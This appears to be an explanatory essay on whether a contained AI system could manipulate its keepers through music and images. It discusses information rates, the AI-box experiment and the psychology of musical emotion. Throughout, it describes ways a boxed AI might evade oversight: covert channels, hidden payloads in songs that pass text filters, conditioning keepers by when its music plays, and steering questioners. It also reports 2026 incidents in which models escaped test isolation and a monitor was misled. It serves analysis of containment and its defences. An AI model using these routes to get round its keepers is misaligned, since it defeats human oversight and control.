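# Can music and images carry manipulation out of a contained AI system?

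## What a contained AI system is, and why its music and pictures might matter

A contained AI system is one whose keepers stop it from acting on the world except through outputs they allow and inspect. People who write about AI safety also call this arrangement boxing or confinement. The keepers may be the company that trained the system, a government laboratory testing it, or a single engineer. They run it on computers with no route to the internet, give it no machines to operate, and release only certain outputs, such as an answer, a proof, or a design, after a person or a program has checked them.

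A song or a picture could be one of those things. Suppose the keepers ask for some music, read the lyrics, find nothing wrong with them and play the recording in the office. They have checked only the words. If the rest of the recording can change how the people in the office feel, and through that what they do, a system might use music to serve some end of its own, and nobody reading the lyrics would notice. The same worry applies to images and video. Music, images and videos made to be heard or looked at are called aesthetic outputs, as distinct from text made to be read.

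Music and pictures might carry manipulation mainly because people react to them without putting the reaction into words. This isn't a strong reason by itself, since a reaction doesn't necessarily lead someone to do something harmful, such as hand over a password.

### What the keepers cut off and what they let out

In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher explains that, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account, boxing (containment) means limiting the information the AI receives and minimizing the actions it can perform.

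Keepers can restrict a contained AI system's output most tightly by asking it a few multiple-choice questions and reading nothing else. Babcock, in slides on containment from the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, calls this the strictest possible policy because a few bits of output (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) leave no room for tricks. Allowing typed text is less strict, and allowing sound and pictures is less strict still, since their files hold far more data than a page of prose.

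The people containing the system also have to decide who sees its output. As rules of thumb, Babcock considers publishing an output much riskier than showing it to developers, and considers an output safer if the system optimised it for a known objective other than persuasion. A chess move easily meets the second condition, but a song is harder to judge because its known objective is already to affect the listener.

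Many keepers would put a text filter between the system and the people. A text filter is a check, by software or by people, on the words that a system produces, including lyrics and captions. It can catch a threat in a verse or an instruction in a caption. It has nothing to read in a chord sequence or a colour scheme. (Filters that examine images and sound exist as well, so the gap in a text filter need not be a gap in the whole arrangement.)

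### How the worry about outputs arose

The argument started with text. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002) presents a dispute between two people. One wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other answers that an AI well beyond human intelligence would talk its way out through that channel, because "Humans are not secure."

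Yudkowsky offered a game to people who could not imagine giving in to an AI. He would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper, who could release it, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper did not release him. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released him. Knowledge (XXG)'s *AI capability control*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, includes his later note on three more games, of which he won one and lost two. Other people also played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one player's account.

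Yudkowsky won three of the five games using only typed text, which is a surprising record. But the rules forbade either player to reveal what happened in the chat, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were also pretending, so a gatekeeper had much less to lose by giving in than someone guarding a real system would.

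For songs and pictures the game cuts two ways. Everything in it happened in typed words, so if the results mean anything, they mean that plain text may already be enough. Keepers who allow text and worry about music then need to know what the music *adds*. On the other hand, Yudkowsky's rules left out the kind of influence that music would most plausibly have. The AI player could win only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily let it go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase did not count, and neither did getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a hidden danger inside a gift would count as a win, with a third party judging, but left it for others to try. Somebody whom a song has made a little more trusting, and who then skips a check, has not released anything knowingly. (Music does appear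 in the rules once, as a defence. The gatekeeper may not turn away from the terminal and listen to classical music for two hours.)

Eight years later, the philosopher David Chalmers made the more general argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He imagined a "leakproof" arrangement in which developers build advanced AI inside a simulated world, study it there, and let nothing out until they know the AI is benign. He concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. Since people can also let the system out, anything that affects them could in principle lead to its release.

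Chalmers added the condition that the system has to know something about its observers. A leakproof arrangement would therefore also require keepers to stop information from leaking *in*, because a superintelligence with access to human texts could model human psychology and then behave in whatever way would get its observers to release it. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, so it is already too late for that precaution when containment starts.

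This shows that any useful system has some influence, but not that the influence is large or that anyone could steer it. A keeper who reads a single "yes" has received information from the system, but very little follows from that. To go further, Chalmers assumed that a superintelligence could work out which communications would get it released. He thought that containing a superintelligence was almost certainly hopeless, but that the prospects were better for earlier and weaker systems, and he recommended trying it for those. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, claiming only that it might delay harm.

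Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since argued that a contained AI could be dangerous without manipulating anyone. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, describes an AI that is allowed to talk to one person, Alice, who is supposed to build miraculous new technology from what it tells her. Alice will carry out many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. A song doesn't give Alice anything to build, so it could be dangerous only through its effect on her. The case for worrying about music is therefore narrower than the case for worrying about blueprints.

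The old Wikipedia text that Knowledge (XXG) reproduces suggests that pictures might be worse than words. Keepers could restrict an AI to a low-bandwidth, text-only link, which would at least rule out "emotive imagery" or some kind of hypothetical "hypnotic pattern". The origin of the phrase is unclear. It combines two ideas, and the first is much more credible than the second. Charities and advertisers use emotive imagery every day, and anyone can study how well it works. A hypnotic pattern would be an image that takes hold of viewers whatever they think of it, and the passage gives no example of one.

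### Containment in late 2026

For some years, boxing seemed outdated. Yudkowsky and Soares called it "quaint" because AI companies were connecting their systems to everything they could. A series of security incidents in 2026 revived interest in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current practice, which is to use sandboxed (walled-off) environments during research, monitor a model closely while staff use it internally, and add further safeguards once it is released to the public. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the most advanced models use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live one.

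Containment in the strict sense applies mostly while a model is in training or testing, when only staff see its outputs. After release, the public sees them too.

None of the incidents involved art. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In OpenAI's incident, isolation controls were in place, but the company's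 models circumvented them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026).

In Anthropic's four cases, the route out was a network connection, and no model used music to manipulate the people guarding it. This is some evidence about where containment is currently weak, but not much about music, since these were hacking exercises and nobody had asked the models to make any.

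Anthropic checked afterwards whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as a simulation. An inspector can therefore misjudge plain text that it has read in full, even when the inspector is software with no moods to manipulate.

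### What would have to be true

Arguments about this subject go wrong quickly when people use "influence" for everything, so a few words need fixing.

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it. A good argument persuades without manipulating. An anti-smoking film might show a diseased lung while sad violins play. Viewers learn something true about smoking from the picture but nothing from the violins, so if the film works better with the violins, the extra effect did not come from information. Whether it is wrong to use the violins is a separate question. Most people gladly accept a film score, partly because they know it is there and what it is for.

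Arousal is how activated a person's body and mind are, from drowsy to excited. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. One can change without the other. Terror and delight are both high in arousal, and boredom and contentment are both low, but terror and boredom are unpleasant while delight and contentment are pleasant. A piece of music might raise a listener's pulse without making the listener any happier, so a study that measures only arousal or only valence can miss the music's effect.

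With those words in hand, the worry about a contained system's music and pictures comes apart into four claims:

1. The output carries something that the filter does not check.
2. That something changes the state of the person who hears or sees it.
3. The changed state changes what the person does.
4. The system can aim that change at an end of its own.

All four have to hold, but some are easier to believe than others. A melody gets past a text filter almost by definition, but how much it can carry is an open question. Most listeners would agree that music changes how people feel, though they might be wrong about how much and for how long. Everyday intuition is a poor guide to whether those feelings change what people do, since a gatekeeper can be sad or elated and still follow procedure.

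Manipulation also has to be aimed, and a song can be popular and affect people in ways that nobody planned. To manipulate people, a contained system would need to predict which sounds or images lead which people to which acts, and it would need a goal that those acts serve. Prediction requires knowledge of the audience, so Chalmers's point about information leaking in matters again here. Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents that the models pursued any goal beyond the task they had been set, but that finding covers a few models in seven test runs, and later models could differ.

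A weak effect at one step weakens the effect at the next, because the effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a song shifts a listener's mood by half of the usual spread between people, and that a mood shift of one full spread moves some behaviour by a third of its own usual spread. Then the song, working through mood alone, moves the behaviour by a sixth of its usual spread. A listener would notice the change in mood at once, but a researcher would need a large experiment to detect the change in behaviour.

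Whether a sixth is reassuring depends on how many people are listening. If a song raises the chance of some act from 1.0% to 1.1%, it will almost certainly make no difference with three keepers in a locked room, but among a million listeners, about a thousand more people will do the thing. This supports Babcock's rule that publishing an output is riskier than showing it to developers. It also means that whether a song could get the system released and whether songs could shift a population may have different answers. A system whose songs reach a million people is barely contained in any ordinary sense, even if its keepers inspected and allowed every song.

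## How many bits a song or picture carries, and how many a person takes in

How much a song can carry past a text filter depends on whether a computer or a person receives it. A computer with a copy of the file can use every number in it. A person who hears the song through a loudspeaker takes in a tiny fraction of that, however hard they concentrate. The two cases need separate estimates because computer security has mostly dealt with machines that read files, while the worry about manipulation concerns people who listen.

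### Bits and channel capacity

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much likelier, getting it is less of a surprise and carries less information. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a theory of how people use computers, gives the general definition, which comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. The information in a message x is

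I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that message. A fair coin that comes up heads gives one bit, and the name of the winner among eight equally matched horses gives three. A message that the receiver was certain to get gives none, even if it is a thousand pages long.

A letter of English text would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but it carries less because readers can usually guess what comes next. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the standard estimate of about one bit per character.

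Channel capacity is the largest number of bits per second that can pass reliably from a sender to a given receiver. Noise limits it. For a channel that carries a range of frequencies B (in hertz), with signal power S and steady random noise of power N, Shannon's formula is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A CD can hold frequencies up to 22,050 hertz. With 16-bit samples, the loudest sound is roughly 2³² (about four billion) times as powerful as the noise that rounding adds. The capacity of each stereo channel is therefore about 22,050 × 32, or 705,600 bits per second. Multiplying 44,100 samples per second by 16 bits gives the same number.

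In an office, the same music is heard over fans and conversation. If the loudspeaker reproduces frequencies up to 15,000 hertz and the music is a thousand times as powerful as the background noise, the capacity drops to about 150,000 bits per second, so even a perfect microphone on the desk couldn't recover everything on the disc.

A sender can approach this limit only by using a code that suits the channel and that the receiver knows, and someone who just happens to be in the room doesn't know any such code.

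### Covert channels

Shannon's theory deals with channels that people use on purpose. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson pointed out that a program can also send messages through things nobody meant as channels. He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks every file and message, the program can vary how hard the computer works, and the owner can read off the data by watching the load from outside. Lampson called this a covert channel. A contained AI system could do something similar by varying how long it takes to finish each song.

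Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths that nobody intended to carry information. He put the bill for using the program in a separate class, because the program's owner is supposed to receive a copy and the program could encode something extra in it. A song with hidden data is more like the bill. Later writers have often used "covert channel" for both.

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, ranked covert channels by speed. It treated those slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It called for systems to be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. It classed anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many older computer terminals ran at about that speed.

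Those limits make sense for secrets, since each leaked bit can reveal more of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years. It's much less clear what the limits would mean for manipulation. Any open conversation between a keeper and a contained system carries far more than one bit per second, and no one can judge from the speed alone whether the keeper is in danger.

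### What a machine or an accomplice could read

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recall a hackathon demonstration from early 2025. Two voice agents were speaking English to each other, each confirmed that the other was also an AI, and they switched to a modem-like stream of sound that no human listener could follow. Nothing about this was secret, as anyone nearby would have heard the noise. If a system put a payload in a song instead, people nearby would hear only the song. (A payload is the hidden data that a media file carries in addition to what people hear or see.)

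Published watermarks give some idea of how large a hidden message can be and still survive ordinary handling. A watermark is a hidden mark that software can find later, for instance to recognise a file as AI-made. In audio, AudioSeal (2024) carries a 16-bit message, enough to tell 65,536 sources apart, and WavMark (2023) carries up to 32 bits per second of sound. In images, Stable Signature (2023) carries 48 bits per picture. StegaStamp (2020) carries 56 bits after error correction, and software can still read them from a photograph of the printed picture.

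These payloads are tiny compared with the files that carry them, but they have grown. In *We Can Hide More Bits* (2025), Petrov and colleagues trained a system that puts 1,024 bits in an image, four times as many as the system they scaled up to build it. They also calculated that images could in theory hold orders of magnitude more bits than current methods can hide in them.

At WavMark's top rate, a three-minute song would hold 5,760 bits. That's plenty for a password, a short set of instructions to another program, or a note to a later copy of the same model. If nobody alters the file at all, the only hard limit is the size of the file, though the payload has to be smaller than that for the song to still sound like a song. (This is one reason to consider re-encoding files as a defence.)

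A payload encoded in a song can't manipulate the person who hears it, because people can't decode it. It matters for containment if another machine receives the file or picks up the sound and can decode it. The phones and transcription software in an office won't decode a payload unless somebody has set them up to do it. Two copies of the same AI model are a harder case, because they might be able to work out a shared code without arranging it beforehand.

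### What a person takes in

Estimates of how many bits a person takes in come from two kinds of measurement. Physiologists record from nerve cells and calculate how many different signals the cells could send. Their estimates are thousands or millions of times larger than those of psychologists, who watch what people do and calculate how many different things they could have done.

Xie and Alanwar describe recordings that imply a guinea pig's retina sends about 875,000 bits per second. Scaling up to the million output cells of a human retina gives about 10 million. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* cites 4.3 million bits per second for the visual system. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the retina at 1 million and into the visual cortex at only 10,000. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's upper limit at 100 million, assuming stimuli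 strong enough to drive every fibre hard.

The figures for hearing are older. Work from the 1950s gave about 8,000 bits per second, and a table from the 1980s gave 100,000. Xie and Alanwar consider the sensory estimates accurate to about an order of magnitude, so a reasonable range for hearing is 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, a picture can deliver a hundred to a thousand times as much to the nervous system as a sound in the same time.

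Most of that advantage disappears by the time a person acts on the information. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of human performance and found that people work at around 10 bits per second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit. Finger speed could be what limits typing, so they also looked at feats of pure perception. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspects it for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled deck of cards reached 17.7 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising strings of ones and zeros reached 4.9.

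Some activities are faster, such as reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second in Zheng and Meister's table, and recognising objects, at 30 to 50. Two figures are in circulation for speech. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, an article from the French national research centre (CNRS), reports about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, depending on the language, and people speak the denser languages more slowly. Zheng and Meister get only 13 bits per second for a listener following a talk in English. Most of the gap probably comes from how much each method assumes the listener can guess. The higher figure comes from predicting one syllable at a time, while the lower one assumes that the listener uses everything they know about English.

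Music seems to fall in the same range. In *Human information processing in complex networks*, Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) measured how unpredictable the next note is in eight pieces, and found values from 3.1 bits per note for a Bach fugue to 5.0 for "Bohemian Rhapsody". Listeners don't know the exact odds of each note, which by their model adds between half a bit and one bit of surprise. At four notes a second, a tune would therefore deliver roughly 16 to 22 bits per second. Language scored higher on both measures, and Lynn and colleagues suggest this may be because music is meant to entertain rather than to communicate quickly. But their count leaves out timbre, loudness and the singer's voice, which may be what moves people most.

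### What the figure of ten bits leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10 bits per second. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person processes. Standing up, walking and recovering from a stumble require the body to react to a great deal of sensory information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he also called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

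The objection matters here because people tap their feet to music without deciding to. But foot-tapping is weak evidence that music transmits megabits to people unnoticed, because a steady beat carries very little information. After a few bars, the listener knows when the next beat will come. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argue that the brain can encode the predictable parts of its input using almost no resources, and that a person's real processing rate is the rate at which they deal with surprises. They found that this rate rises with the difficulty of the task, so there's no reason to treat 10 bits per second as a constant either.

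A more important limitation is that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task (Jiang, 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). If a typist presses the right key harder than usual, the text comes out the same, so the extra force isn't counted. If a song made the typist angry and they pressed every key harder as a result, the rate still wouldn't change. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore measures how much a person can learn and act on, but not how the person feels.

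### A three-minute song and a glance at a picture

A three-minute song in CD quality has two channels of 705,600 bits per second each, or about 254 million bits in total. A listener who takes in between 10 and 50 bits per second gets between 1,800 and 9,000 bits from it. At one bit per character, this is roughly one to three pages of text.

| | Bits per second | Bits in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
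| Stereo CD recording | 1,411,200 | 254 million |
| Hearing | 10,000–100,000 | 1.8–18 million |
| Audio watermark at WavMark's top rate | 32 | 5,760 |
| What a listener can learn and act on | 10–50 | 1,800–9,000 |

By these numbers, a listener could report or use between one bit in 28,000 and one in 141,000. A robust watermark could hold about as much information as an attentive listener takes in.

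An uncompressed image of one million pixels holds 24 million bits. At the rate for recognising objects, a person takes in 15 to 25 bits from a half-second glance, enough to identify the main thing in the picture and not much else. In ten seconds, they might take in a few hundred bits.

Many people will find this hard to believe because a picture seems richly detailed all at once, an impression Zheng and Meister call an illusion. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point a person is looking at, and the rest seems sharp because they can always look there and check. Zheng and Meister also discuss an artist who draws whole cities from memory after a helicopter ride. If he got 1,000 buildings right after 45 minutes in the air, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second.

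Most of the data in a picture file isn't what a viewer would call its content. Xie and Alanwar mention a compression method that stores a caption and a rough sketch of the image in only 0.003 bits per pixel, then has an AI model redraw it realistically. A million-pixel image would take 3,000 bits, about a page of text.

If the danger from a song or picture depended on how much a person could learn from it, keepers would have less to worry about. A song would be about as dangerous as a few pages of prose, which they could read in advance, and a picture glimpsed on a wall would be about as dangerous as a short phrase.

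### Why capacity is not influence

The number of bits in a message has very little to do with its effect on the person who receives it. A fire alarm carries one bit and can empty a tower block. If a keeper asks whether a chemical plant's new control software is safe and the answer is yes, that answer also carries at most one bit.

This works because the receiver already has nearly everything needed to act on the message. People in the tower block know what the alarm means and where the stairs are, and they already want to escape a fire. Jiang makes the same point about language, where a few words can draw on a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener share. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that both people own, where the number is short however long the entry is.

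*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses the problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose an oracle's keepers let it answer only yes, no or undecided. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The oracle can still steer the people who ask, because they will act on each answer and use it to choose their next question. After ten questions, it has sent fewer than 16 bits but picked one of 59,049 possible sequences of answers, and some of those could lead its keepers to build very different things.

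The keepers have some control, since the oracle can choose only among the paths their questions allow. If all ten questions are about the boiling points of solvents, it may have no path worth choosing. This is a good reason to limit output strictly, and it supports Babcock's view that allowing only a few multiple-choice answers is the strictest policy available. But the protection comes from limiting which decisions depend on the answers, and the bit count is a poor guide to that.

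A small influence looks even smaller when measured in bits. Suppose a keeper approves 50% of requests when the office is quiet and 60% when a certain song is playing, and the song plays half of the time. Seeing a single decision would give an observer about 0.007 bits of information about whether the song was playing. The song is nearly useless as a communication channel, even though one more request in ten gets through while it plays. A security team that measured this channel by the Orange Book's standard would find nothing to worry about unless the keeper made well over a hundred decisions a second.

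Limits on bandwidth therefore work much better against an accomplice collecting hidden data than against a person listening to the music. Suppose the keepers accept only a written score, which their own software plays. At four notes a second, a three-minute tune has 720 notes. By Lynn and colleagues' measure, these carry roughly 2,200 to 3,600 bits, plus something for rhythm and loudness. The keepers have removed more than 99.99% of the data in the CD version, so an accomplice hoping for a large payload has lost almost all of it. The people in the office still hear the tune, and it probably still makes them sad if the CD version would have.

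### Does changing someone's state matter more than the bits?

Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *You Are in Control of Your State* that counting conscious bits misses the point, because a person's state (their mood, tiredness, stress and so on) decides what they do with whatever they take in. They describe a student who gets the same comment from an examiner on two essays, a week apart. The first time, the student rewrites for two hours, and the second time, the student closes the document and doesn't return to it for three days. They conclude that anyone who wants to change what people do should act on people's state rather than on the narrow conscious channel.

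The paper is weak evidence. It is a position paper that reports only general impressions from a behavioural platform with more than 200,000 users, and it explicitly makes no claim that any specific intervention works. The student's story can also be used to argue both for and against the risk of manipulation. If the same comment can have opposite effects a week apart, so can the same song, and a system that can't tell which kind of week a keeper is having will often produce the opposite of the intended effect.

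The argument doesn't depend on that paper, though, and part of it is right. Zheng and Meister, who defend a low estimate of human information rates, give two of the best examples of how much a few bits can do. In the first, researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40. Fully learning that difference takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The other example is dopamine, a chemical messenger that changes the connections between cells in the retina. A change in its concentration, which is a single number, alters vision across the whole visual field.

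So something that uses little capacity can still affect much of a person's nervous system, and a song might do this by changing the listener's mood. If it can, the 1,800 to 9,000 bits in the table don't usefully limit the effect.

The examples don't support the stronger idea that music can give people detailed instructions without their awareness. Zheng and Meister consider whether unconscious routes bring far more information into the brain than people can report, and find no convincing account of how that would work. The dopamine change is wide but crude, because it does the same thing everywhere. A mood is probably crude in the same way. If people could distinguish ten levels of arousal and ten levels of valence, there would be 100 moods, and picking one would take 6.6 bits. A keeper can't learn from a mood which door to open or what to type, but the mood could matter a lot if the keeper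 is already considering whether to open a particular door.

Holding people in a chosen state is harder than pushing them into it once, because moods drift. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved a minimum for this kind of task. A controller has to receive information about the thing it controls at least as fast as random drift would spread that thing out if the controller stopped. Their simplest case is a switch that flips by itself between two positions at rate γ. Keeping it in the chosen position a fraction ρ of the time takes at least

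(2ρ − 1) γ log₂(ρ / (1 − ρ))

bits per unit of time. Suppose that a keeper behaved like the switch and drifted between careful and careless at a rate of once an hour. A system that wanted the keeper careless 90% of the time would need at least 2.5 bits an hour, and for 99% it would need 6.5. Nobody has shown that human moods follow this model, and the formula assumes that the system has songs that work. But it suggests that the information needed could be thousands of times less than a single song supplies, so a cap on output would have to be absurdly tight to prevent this kind of control.

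The information in that formula has to come from the keeper, which makes it easier for keepers to withhold. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without any information. If keepers reveal nothing about how they are feeling, the contained AI is limited to what it can do without that information, such as playing everyone the same sad song in the hope that it works. If its only aim was to make people less predictable, it might not need any information from them, because Leighton and colleagues found that spreading a system out more widely than it would spread by itself can require no information.

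## How music changes mood and bodily arousal

A listener can recognise that a song is sad without feeling sad. Psychologists distinguish perceiving an emotion in music from feeling it, and Juslin and Västfjäll complain in *Emotional responses to music* (2008) that most studies had dealt only with perceiving. To manipulate a keeper, a contained system's songs would have to change what the keeper feels, because a keeper who only notices that the music is gloomy will presumably make the same decisions as before.

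Some scholars have denied that music produces real emotions. On the usual theory, people feel an emotion when they judge that something affects their goals, as when a harsh review upsets a writer who wants to be published. A cello sonata doesn't help or hinder anybody's goals, so it's unclear why it would make anyone sad. Juslin and Västfjäll answer that emotions can also arise in other ways, and they describe six. Juslin (2014), in *Music and Emotion*, lists eight. These are hypotheses, some much better tested than others. Juslin and Västfjäll found 1,033 articles on music and emotion in one database, and only one of them set out to test a theory of how music produces feelings.

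The eight mechanisms differ in how much a composer must know about the listener, which matters a great deal if the composer is an AI system that has had no contact with the people overseeing it.

### Sounds that affect almost anyone

The simplest mechanism is a reflex in the brain stem, an ancient part of the brain that also helps control breathing and heart rate. The brain stem raises a listener's arousal in less than a second when sounds are sudden, loud, harsh or fast, because such sounds can mean that something urgent is happening. In Haydn's "Surprise" Symphony, one loud chord from the whole orchestra interrupts a soft, simple tune, and it can startle people who know nothing about Haydn. Even before birth, a baby's heart speeds up when loud music plays and slows down a little when the music is soft. The reflex can make someone alert or uncomfortable, but Juslin and Västfjäll find it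 unclear how it could produce a specific emotion such as pride.

Rhythmic entrainment, if it worked, would give a composer much finer control over a listener's arousal. In theory, a body rhythm such as the pulse drifts towards the beat of the music until the two match, which makes the listener feel more excited or calmer. The standard example is a clubber whose heart speeds up to match the techno. A system that could do this to a keeper could set the keeper's arousal just by choosing a tempo.

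In 2024, Juslin, Harmat and colleagues tested whether heart rate follows a musical beat in 36 listeners (*Rhythmic Entrainment of Heart Rate as a Mechanism for Musical Emotion Induction*). They measured each person's heart rate, then played two minutes of rhythmic ambient music with a beat 3% or 30% faster or slower than that person's heart. Heart rate didn't follow the beat. It rose by about 3% on average whether the music was faster or slower, which is roughly two beats a minute for someone with a pulse of 70. When the beat was 3% faster, heart rate and tempo ended up almost perfectly matched, so an experiment with only that condition would have appeared to prove that the heart follows the music.

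In two older experiments, from 1972 and 1993, researchers reported steering listeners' heart rates with a beat that a machine kept adjusting to their pulse. Mütze and colleagues tried a similar setup in 2020 and found little sign of the effect. Rhythm seems to raise arousal slightly, but there's no good evidence that tempo can set a listener's pulse.

Emotional contagion is more promising for a composer who wants to produce a particular feeling. Sad people tend to speak slowly, quietly and at a low pitch. A slow, quiet, low cello melody shares these features, and listeners may inwardly mimic it and become a little sad themselves. Instruments can also exaggerate the features of an emotional voice. An angry voice is fast, loud and harsh, and an electric guitar can exceed any voice in all three.

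Juslin and Västfjäll think that culture makes little difference to contagion. Children of three or four can already recognise basic emotions in music, and Putkinen (2025) describes this ability as apparently universal, since people can infer emotions from the music of cultures they have never been exposed to. Contagion itself is less certain than recognition. Juslin and Västfjäll admit that it remains speculative for music, and *The CODA Model*, a 2022 review of theories of musical emotion, cites several critics who find the idea too vague. A scheme described in *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* groups contagion with personal memories, among the associations that listeners bring to the music. If that's right, a sad-sounding cello might sadden only people who have learned to associate that sound with sadness.

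### Styles that a listener has learned

Someone who knows Western music and hears a melody climb from E to F sharp will expect G sharp next. If a different note comes, or G sharp comes late, the listener may feel surprised or tense, then relieved when the tune resolves. An avant-garde piece with no clear key can make people anxious because they never find out where it is going. This mechanism, called musical expectancy, depends heavily on learning. In one study, five-year-olds failed to reject badly wrong chords, but by age nine children laughed at them.

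Aesthetic judgement also depends on culture and taste. A concertgoer might feel admiration for a pianist's skill or the beauty of the piece. According to Juslin, listeners judge music by their own criteria, such as beauty and novelty. They always like or dislike it to some degree, but they feel an emotion only if they judge it extraordinarily good or bad.

A system trained on human writing and music will already have learned the conventions of many styles, so it only has to identify which ones its keepers grew up with. It could probably infer that from the language they use.

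### Associations and memories

The other three mechanisms depend on the listener's own past or imagination. One is evaluative conditioning, or learned association. If a song has often played at parties that someone enjoyed, it may make them happy later, even if they think it's a bad song and don't remember the parties. In experiments from the 1950s, Razran found that giving people free lunches changed their attitudes to pieces of music, paintings and photographs, at least when they didn't realise that this was the aim. These associations are unusually hard to unlearn.

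Music can affect mood through episodic memory, in which the listener consciously recalls an event. A song that was playing when a couple met can bring back the evening and the feelings that went with it. Older adults respond most strongly to music that was popular when they were young, and people generally recall more from the ages of about 15 to 25 than from the years before or after. Music can also prompt visual imagery, such as a calm landscape during a piece of new-age music, and the imagery evokes the feeling. Listeners can largely choose these images and can dismiss one they don't like.

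A composer who doesn't know the listener can't do much with any of this, because a new song has no memories attached to it, such as of the day two people met. The system could guess from a keeper's age which decade to imitate (roughly the 1990s for someone who is 50 in 2026), but it wouldn't know whether those years were happy or miserable for the keeper.

The system could, however, create new associations if it could influence when its music plays. If the keepers always played its songs at their Friday lunch, after a few months the songs might make them feel good by association with the food, as in Razran's lunch experiments. The system wouldn't need to know anything about the keepers for this to happen. Keepers can prevent it fairly easily by choosing for themselves when the music plays and varying the times.

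Several mechanisms can operate at once and produce conflicting emotions. A cheerful tune can make someone happy by contagion and also sad because it reminds them of a funeral where it was played. Juslin also suggests that one level of the brain can treat an emotion from a film or a piece of music as real while higher levels discount it, which would explain why audiences don't flee when they hear frightening film music.

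Juslin reports laboratory experiments that produced nostalgia through memories, sadness through contagion and anxiety through thwarted expectations, so researchers can activate at least some of these mechanisms on purpose. But those researchers chose the music to activate a particular mechanism, and ordinary listening is much less controlled.

### Chills and dopamine

The best-known brain evidence concerns chills, the shivers that some people get at the high point of a favourite piece. Salimpoor and colleagues (2011) tested whether the brain releases dopamine during chills, as it does in response to food and money. They injected volunteers with a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with the tracer for these receptors, so when the brain releases more dopamine, less tracer attaches, and a PET scanner can measure the difference.

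The study had only eight volunteers, who all reliably got chills from music. They listened to their own favourite pieces and to each other's, so one person's favourite could serve as another's neutral music. While they listened to their own music, tracer binding fell by 6.4% to 9.2% across six parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward. Their heart rate, breathing and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose. The team also scanned them with functional MRI, which follows blood flow from second to second, and found that one part of the striatum, the caudate, was most active in the 15 seconds before a chill, while another, the nucleus accumbens, was most active during it.

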